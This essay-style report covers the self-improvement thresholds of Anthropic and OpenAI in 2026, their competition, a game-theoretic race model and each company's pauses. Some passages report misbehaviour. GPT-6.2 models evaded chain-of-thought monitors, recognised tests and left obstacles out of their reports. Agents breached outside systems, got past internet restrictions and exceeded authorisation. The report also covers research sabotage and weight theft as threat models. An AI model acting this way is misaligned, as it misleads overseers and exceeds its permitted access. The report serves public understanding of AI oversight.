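Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026 and gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is the replacement test, which a model meets if it could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is the pace test, which is met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the main passages of the policy.

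The pace test compares Anthropic's present pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a burst of hiring or chip-buying wouldn't count by itself. To declare the test met, Anthropic must also judge that continuing the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration.

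The condition about causes is fairly easy to meet. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and Tadepalli attributes less than half, but either share could count as "substantial". The choice of baseline matters more. METR measured the speed-up against a period when Anthropic may have been unusually slow. Compared with a more normal rate, the company's progress would fall well short of a doubling.

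The replacement test used to be easier to meet. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic planned in 2025 to strengthen security once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Under the current test, a model could do that job and still be far from replacing everyone.

### OpenAI's levels, and one system under both policies

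OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. The company uses it to rate each model's abilities in several categories, including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the two levels that matter are High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

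OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two signs. The first is an agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The second is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, measured by improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI changed these definitions in autumn 2026. In September, it still described the Critical level for cybersecurity in almost the same words as the 2025 text, and in November it used the same names for the levels. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the wording for self-improvement also stayed the same.

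The two policies mostly measure different things. Anthropic's pace test is about the company, including its staff, chips and models, while OpenAI's High level is about what one model can do for researchers. They overlap in part, since Anthropic's replacement test is about a model and one of OpenAI's signs of a Critical model is about pace.

Suppose an agent made every researcher 2.5 times as productive, which is Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI would probably rate it High, because a single good assistant would hardly more than double a researcher's output. But if half of the old pace came from larger training runs, and computing for experiments grows as before, then by Greenblatt's formula overall progress would be only 1.33 times the old rate, well short of what Anthropic's pace test requires. The table shows what happens as the agent improves, with 2024's pace as the old pace.

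| Researcher uplift | Overall pace | Anthropic's pace test | OpenAI's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.33 times the old one | Not met | Probably High |
| 7.4 | 2 times | Met, if further acceleration seems likely | High |
| 54 | 5 times | Met, on the same condition | Critical, if the pace lasts several months |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's High level is the earliest warning, and its Critical level comes far later than Anthropic's. The order could change if an agent was superhuman at research but so expensive to run that it barely affected the pace of progress. OpenAI could call that agent Critical at once, but it would not meet Anthropic's pace test and might fail Anthropic's replacement test because of its cost.

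The agent's effect on progress also depends on how much computing the company has for experiments. If the agent tripled the researchers' output and the company also tripled its computing for experiments, algorithmic progress would be three times as fast and overall progress twice as fast. A company with fewer chips could use the same agent and stay well below the threshold. OpenAI would rate the agent High at either company.

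### Anthropic's change of verdict

In February 2026, in one of its periodic risk reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report in May and agreed, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

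METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. METR repeated the criticism in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written in response to changes Anthropic planned to make.

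The next report, published on 14 August, disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of research tasks had saturated, so Anthropic could no longer use them to measure how far a new model was from the threshold.

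That left the pace of progress as a more useful guide. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought it had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

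METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted text and published its findings on 5 November, the same day as its larger assessment of Anthropic. It calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, or almost two years' progress in one year. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Readers would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold.

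The data are also far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the August report covered. But Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The two views are compatible, because a factor near 2 makes the crossing plausible without making it likely, and the policy also requires a plausible causal role for AI.

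Anthropic had begun to change its position in its share-sale prospectus before METR published. In the original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

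On 6 November, Cotra argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed the statement about current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

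These statements can all be true because they concern different dates and subjects. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, the system card covered one model, and the final amendment concerned the company's future pace. The policy explicitly allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, so the company can truthfully report that it has not crossed a threshold and still act because it expects to cross it.

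Writing the policy this way makes sense because a model takes months to develop, so a jump in its score reflects research that has already finished. A company that waited for such jumps would act too late, possibly by more than one generation of models.

But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a score. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR says the material Anthropic removed from METR's larger assessment included forecasts for future models. Anthropic also hasn't explained what changed between 2 and 10 November. The publication of METR's reports probably wasn't the reason, because Anthropic had supplied the data and had already read the assessment to redact it. Anthropic may simply have finished making a decision that was under way on 2 November.

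### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

The threshold OpenAI has crossed concerns only a model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. OpenAI calls Astra the first model with this rating that it is "deploying externally", so an unreleased model may have reached High earlier.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests that OpenAI used. Two belong to an initial stage:

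- Given the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment, the model must find out what went wrong.
- The model must write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version, with the same output.

The other three belong to a secondary stage:

- The model must cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- It must improve an already trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing.
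- It must build a machine learning system from competition data, which OpenAI ranks against reference solutions.

The two models differ most clearly in training time. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist that predicts an early intelligence explosion, reports that Astra cut the time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%. Astra's version therefore trains 1.75 times as fast as the original, and Sol's 1.17 times. These gains are much larger than Opus 4.8's 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun, presumably because OpenAI's starting code left more room for improvement.

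Mowshowitz points out that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's internal capabilities index. The tests of research skill show a clearer difference between them, which is a reason to rate self-improvement as its own category.

Even so, none of the five tests measures the effect on every researcher compared with 2024, which is what the 2025 definition describes. A model could do well on all of them and still leave researchers waiting for experiments or checking its work. OpenAI has better evidence of this effect, such as the fall in requests for technical help from colleagues. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a full picture but are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. The rating is plausible on that basis. It is also modest compared with what OpenAI calls Critical, because a model with this rating is an excellent assistant that still needs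 human researchers.

A week later, on 23 November, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version also meets the High level. The outlet takes this to mean that the model can speed up AI research, for example by proposing changes to code or training, but still needs human supervision.

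### What the companies have to do

Under the 2025 framework, a High rating in self-improvement calls for strong security controls but does not require OpenAI to stop developing or selling the model. A Critical rating would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards and security controls that level needs.

In the November card, OpenAI describes two ways a High model could cause harm. It could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, by altering test results, producing bad training data or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. The corrupted work could look normal and cause no harm until someone relied on it for a future model. A research agent could also obtain passwords or model weights and run without permission. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment of models during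 internal training and testing.

Some of OpenAI's own findings make this monitoring less reassuring. The monitoring includes having another system read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such a monitor. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting the problems plainly but doubts that the safeguards would be enough "if it mattered most".

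Zinner describes the plans in Anthropic's policy. The company intends to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for threats from insiders, both people and AI systems. It plans ambitious security research and regular checks of its models' alignment, including of their inner workings. Its own testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. The company must also report on its progress and submit those reports to external review. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, interprets the plans as including security good enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

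Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to slow down, because the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic's declaration of 10 November did not list new measures. The company wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy would follow within weeks, along with new steps on safety and security. Postponing its next pretraining run and transferring more than 100 technical staff serve some of the same aims, although neither is among the measures described above.

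Both companies have said they are not ready for what lies beyond these thresholds. OpenAI doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company may update its policy to preserve human control. That would be useful, but Anthropic would be changing its rules after crossing the threshold.

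### Companies as their own judges

Each company wrote its own thresholds, chose the evidence and decided whether it had crossed them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks Anthropic's commitments have weakened. One of his complaints, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is that Anthropic supplemented its scaling policy with a weaker compliance framework that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. This is a serious gap for automated research, because a model can speed up the development of its successor without going on sale. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including delaying Mythos and supporting a California AI safety law.

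Anthropic has also left some of its own checks unused. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report but, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not done so for the August one. METR did review the section on automated research, but readers learned of the 1.97 figure almost three months after the report came out.

Neither company is on record as simply denying that it had crossed its threshold. Anthropic declared its threshold met although its newest public model had not met it, and most of the researchers who had looked at the July data doubted that the company had crossed it by then. OpenAI gave Astra a rating that brings extra duties. But Anthropic made its declaration in a securities filing, where leaving out a serious risk can lead to lawsuits, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages, so investors got a clearer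 warning than people who follow the safety policy. Neither crossing stopped the company from developing or selling models, so admitting it had much milder consequences than admitting to a Critical rating would.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks voluntary policies may not be enough for much longer. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki suggested the two companies' policies could become widely mandated standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved. An auditor would need access to unreleased models and internal forecasts, as well as a common definition. Under the current policies, an agent that makes researchers 2.5 times as productive probably crosses OpenAI's first threshold but stays well short of Anthropic's.

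## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are in a race, and what a race changes

Neither company stopped developing models after crossing its own warning threshold. According to the argument's fifth premise, this is because competition keeps them from holding back. In November 2026, Sam Altman described the rivalry as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A race gives each side a reason to take risks that it wouldn't take alone.

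Two developers are in a race if being first brings a lasting advantage, each changes its plans in response to the other's, and caution slows development. Ordinary commercial competition usually lacks the lasting advantage. If an airline cuts its fares, its rival soon does the same, so the first to cut gains nothing permanent. Newton and Leibniz don't meet the second condition, because they developed calculus separately, without reacting much to each other until they quarrelled over who had been first. If caution didn't slow development, two developers could compete for a lasting advantage and still be as careful as they liked.

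### A model of the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model in which all three conditions hold. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

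A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the parameter µ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but one in ten of its wins would end in disaster, so its chance of winning without disaster would fall to about 49%.

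If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that number. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can't set its safety above 0.3, which is its lead in capability. If it did, the weaker team would drop its own safety almost to zero and win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team still wins, as it does in all three cases, but the chance of disaster is now 70%.

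Knowing a rival's capability can also lead a team to take less risk. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4, a stronger team that knew both numbers would see that it was far enough ahead to take every precaution. If it knew only its own capability, it would accept a 5% risk. The table gives averages over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | Only their own | Everyone's |
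|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. OpenAI and Anthropic know a fair amount about each other's capabilities, since anyone can test a released model, but Altman's "fog" is about safety. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He wants shared safety standards and more openness between competitors. The model gives no reason to oppose that, because the harmful knowledge in it is about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium if each could verify that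 the other was being careful.

The percentages are not estimates of real risk, because the model has one finish line and one choice of safety level, while the two companies release AI models every few weeks and can change course after each release. A commenter on a LessWrong page, *ai arms race*, also objects that developers need some safety just to make their systems work in the real world. For example, most customers would stop paying for an agent that deleted their files.

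### The case for cooperation, and the risk in the word

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined how companies might avoid such a race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all took care, but each is tempted to take less care than the rest. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI then, and Askell later moved to Anthropic.

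In their account, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so and all gain a lot when they do. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone, gains little by cheating, and would suffer badly if nobody cooperated. People can change most of these conditions, for example by using inspections to build trust and legal liability to make cheating less rewarding. If a company fears everyone's carelessness enough, it will prefer to be careful as long as its rivals are. Anthropic describes itself as such a company when it says it would slow down if other developers near the front verifiably did the same.

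Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if there isn't one. People who believe they are in a race may cut corners and refuse to cooperate, which gives the other side a reason to do the same, so a false belief in a race can start a real one. The paper covers governments as well as companies, and the same mechanism applies to both.

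### Leads that last for weeks

GPT-6 Astra had the best score on Epoch's index in September 2026. By late November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was level with Astra's successor, and Google's best model was a point behind. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a one-point gap is less than four weeks of progress. According to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long.

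The commercial lead has lasted longer, but it has also shifted. In spring 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and that Anthropic had caught up. A funding round in late May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

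Anthropic took in $33.2 billion between January and September 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. But its quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz says the company struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, and he blames models that customers disliked and an impressive rival, Astra.

Lasn, a developer who uses Claude every day, argues in the blog post *Anthropic Has No Moat* that nothing keeps Anthropic's customers from leaving once a rival is as good and cheaper, because they can switch models in an afternoon. This fits AFP's figures, which show that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. On the evidence so far, being first pays very well for a few months, which looks more like ordinary competition than a race for a permanent prize.

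### What caution costs

Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals with looser rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) connects that warning with the postponed pretraining run. Lawyers use the risk section of a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning alone isn't strong evidence. Anthropic also makes the more specific claim that new models drive customers' usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

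Safety research itself slows AI progress only a little. Wang and Soni report that it took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July. Moving all of that to improving capabilities would increase the computing used for capabilities by about 6.4%. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up algorithmic progress by less than 3%, or about ten days a year.

Waiting sets a company back far more. If all of a company's progress stopped for six weeks, it would lose about 1.6 points relative to rivals who kept to the recent pace, enough to drop it from first place to third in November's rankings. Postponing a training run would set it back less, because other work would continue. Since the rankings change often, a company that lost first place this way could hope to regain it with its next model.

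Anthropic's spending commitments make a slow quarter harder to withstand. AFP reports that since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at its early 2026 pace, and must pay this however business goes. Including cancellable and planned contracts nearly doubles the total, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion. Lasn's figure for November is $895 billion.

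Anthropic's contract with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) alone will cost it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

However, Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash in October, by Mowshowitz's count. NPR reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, plus $26 billion from a private sale. It could pay for several slow quarters if its owners allowed it.

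Anthropic's owners now include the public, and its staff have more to lose. NPR puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School expects that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will put pressure on the company. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, whatever the business or political pressure.

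Altman has likewise said that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's speed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027, citing safety. The delay also lets it see how investors treat Anthropic.

### Whether each reacts to the other

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra appeared and ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, citing Reuters, describes Opus 5.5 as a response to Astra's success. Anthropic said Amodei's call was mostly about future models that could fully automate AI research, and that today's safeguards would not be enough for such models.

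A model takes months to develop, so Anthropic can't have started Opus 5.5 in response to Astra. Astra could have influenced only the release date, the price and perhaps the final adjustments. Close release dates are weak evidence that one company is responding to the other. If each released a major model every two months without regard to the other, more than a quarter of releases would still fall within eight days of one of the other's. The GPT-6.2 models came eight days after Fable 5.2, which could easily be chance.

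The companies' price changes look a little more like reactions to each other. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. But cheap open models were also pushing prices down, and companies can match each other's prices without being in a race, as airlines do.

A race matters mainly if it makes either company less careful. In the week after Opus 5.5 came out, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, the opposite of what one would expect in a simple race. The best evidence of a race comes from Anthropic's policies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the company's abandoned pledge to pause among critics' complaints. According to his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but won't slow development unless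 the whole industry does.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic delayed Mythos when its leaders felt they were ahead. The stronger team in the Armstrong model also takes more precautions when it has a bigger lead.

### Whether self-improvement would make a lead last

Leads have been short so far, but AI that improves itself might lengthen them. Altman has told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry thinks AI development could end. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

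A constant lead in time can become a growing lead in ability. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, two months later. If software improves at a steady exponential rate, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple, but if each doubling comes sooner than the last, that multiple grows. The table applies this to the growth model used earlier for the feedback loop, where r is the return to research and growth speeds up only if r is above 1. The first three rows assume that the first doubling takes six months. The last row uses Forethought's hypothetical explosion, in which the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before.

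| Path | Leader's software relative to follower's, at the start | After the leader's tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 1.27 times | 1.09 times |
| r = 1 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| r = 1.2 | 1.25 times | 1.55 times |
| Forethought's explosion | 2 times | about 60 times |

Mild compounding therefore wouldn't make a small lead decisive. Even with r at 1.2, a two-month lead would be worth only 55% after almost four years, but in a rapid explosion it would be worth a great deal within eight months. The follower could do better than the table shows by copying the leader's methods, hiring its staff or training on its models' answers. It could do worse if the leader used its advantage to buy up computing power or sabotage rivals.

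The feedback loop of AI helping to build better AI didn't preserve Anthropic's lead in 2026. Anthropic's researchers were using the first Mythos model by March, when the company believed it was several months ahead. Claude then took over more and more of the research, but by September OpenAI had the best score on Epoch's index. The loop was still too weak for us to infer much about what a stronger one would do.

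By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to build its own successors. Two companies that believe this have a reason to race even if the belief is wrong. They would also be racing through a stage of development where mistakes are hard to find. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that self-improving models could pass on flaws that are difficult to detect, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

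### Why each company says it has to compete

Anthropic has long argued that it can't lead on safety without building advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an early example from 2023. A team under Evan Hubinger set out to make a version of Claude that secretly pursued its own goal, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. A very weak model couldn't deceive anyone, so it would have been little use for this experiment. But a model a few months behind the best one would probably give similar results.

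The company has since made a stronger claim, that "you can't do safety from second place". This can't be literally true, because it would mean that only the leading company could do any safety work. Anthropic may mean that governments and rivals pay more attention to the leader, which is plausible. But if OpenAI thought the same, each company would have a safety reason to try to stay ahead of the other.

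Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives for warning about AI. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* describes a view championed by the investor David Sacks, that regulation would protect today's leading companies from new ones and that dire warnings are good advertising for powerful models. The newsletter answers that Anthropic has worried about safety since it began, and that its sincerity also helps its business by attracting researchers. Both can be right about the effects. A company that sincerely believes it must lead will compete about as hard as one that only wants the money.

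OpenAI's reason is nearly the opposite. Altman objects to the idea that one San Francisco laboratory should avoid the risks by holding the technology itself and sharing out the benefits, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026). He expects people to do far more good than harm with AI, and thinks the world should accept some bad consequences in return. In August he said it would be "very, very bad" for one company or government to control AI.

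News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) replies that OpenAI keeps its own leading models closed, although the company had just signed an industry letter defending open ones. Altman's argument also supports having several strong developers more than it supports OpenAI leading, since Google alone could keep Anthropic from having a monopoly.

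Each company is motivated partly by fear that the other will succeed. This fear corresponds to enmity in the Armstrong model, where halving enmity cut the risk by almost half in the two-team example. An enmity of 1 would mean that each company considers a safe AI built by the other to be as bad as a catastrophe. Neither company claims this, so their enmity is presumably well below 1.

### More than two competitors

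Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace for everyone. It identified five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a model, but said three of them, including Meta and xAI, had little to show for it. It described Meta as dysfunctional, with changes of leadership, and said the company had never produced a frontier general-purpose model.

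By November, however, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was close behind Astra and was very well received, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. He thinks SpaceX, which owns xAI, should probably give up on competing and supply computing to others, as it already does to Anthropic. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models. They also sell their own models, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic worries they may favour those. A supplier that profits from a rival's success has less reason to want the rival to fail, but it also has unusual power to slow the rival down.

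Chinese companies compete mainly by releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. One of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Epoch estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, or about five points on its index. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending there, so customers seem to use cheap models for bulk work and pay for Claude when quality matters.

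"Two-company race" therefore fairly describes who set the pace for much of 2026, but it leaves out Google, which could also take the lead. In the Armstrong model, when capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends only on its distance from the nearest rival. That rival could as easily be Google as OpenAI or Anthropic, and any of the three could lose first place if it alone waited a few weeks.

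If all three waited together, they would have about four months before their nearest rivals, the open models, caught up. They might have longer, because some developers train their models on answers from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped improving.

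## Attempts to slow down

A company can slow down even if it fears losing its place, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did several times in 2026. How much these slowdowns count against the argument's fifth premise depends on what stopped and who could restart it. After an incident, a company may halt the work that went wrong until it fixes the cause. It may finish a model but hold back the release while its own staff keep using it for research. It may promise in advance to stop or wait under certain conditions, but it can withdraw the promise. An agreement among companies is harder to abandon if each can see whether the others keep it, and a government can enforce a limit with penalties. By December 2026, no agreement or law limited how fast any American company could develop AI.

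### What stopped, and for how long

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this pledge in the version of its scaling policy that took effect on 24 February, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The fifth premise would lead us to expect this change. When leads last for weeks, a company rarely has one big enough for a pause under the new rule.

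Agents at both companies got into outside systems without permission. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency, and it disclosed a fourth case in September.

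OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August. Its *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, six days after the last hold on training ended.

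Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. Other training continued, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

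OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press links the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI must have resumed evaluation before 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 with a full set of test results, so for that model the pause lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI also has success rates for October, so some research with agents was going on that month.

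In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI has since said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

Anthropic's longest delay came in November, when it postponed its next pretraining run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Staff used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems.

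| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Other training and releases |
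| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Less than eight weeks for GPT-6.2 | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though GPT-6.2 followed in November | Work on GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic, November | Next pretraining run and new frontier releases | At least six weeks for the run, no announced end for the releases | Research with existing models and sales of Fable 5.2 |

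The pauses after incidents are fairly weak evidence that competition allows companies to be cautious. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits and angry customers, so it would probably stop to repair its controls even if it cared only about winning. OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1, but it was selling a better version within two months.

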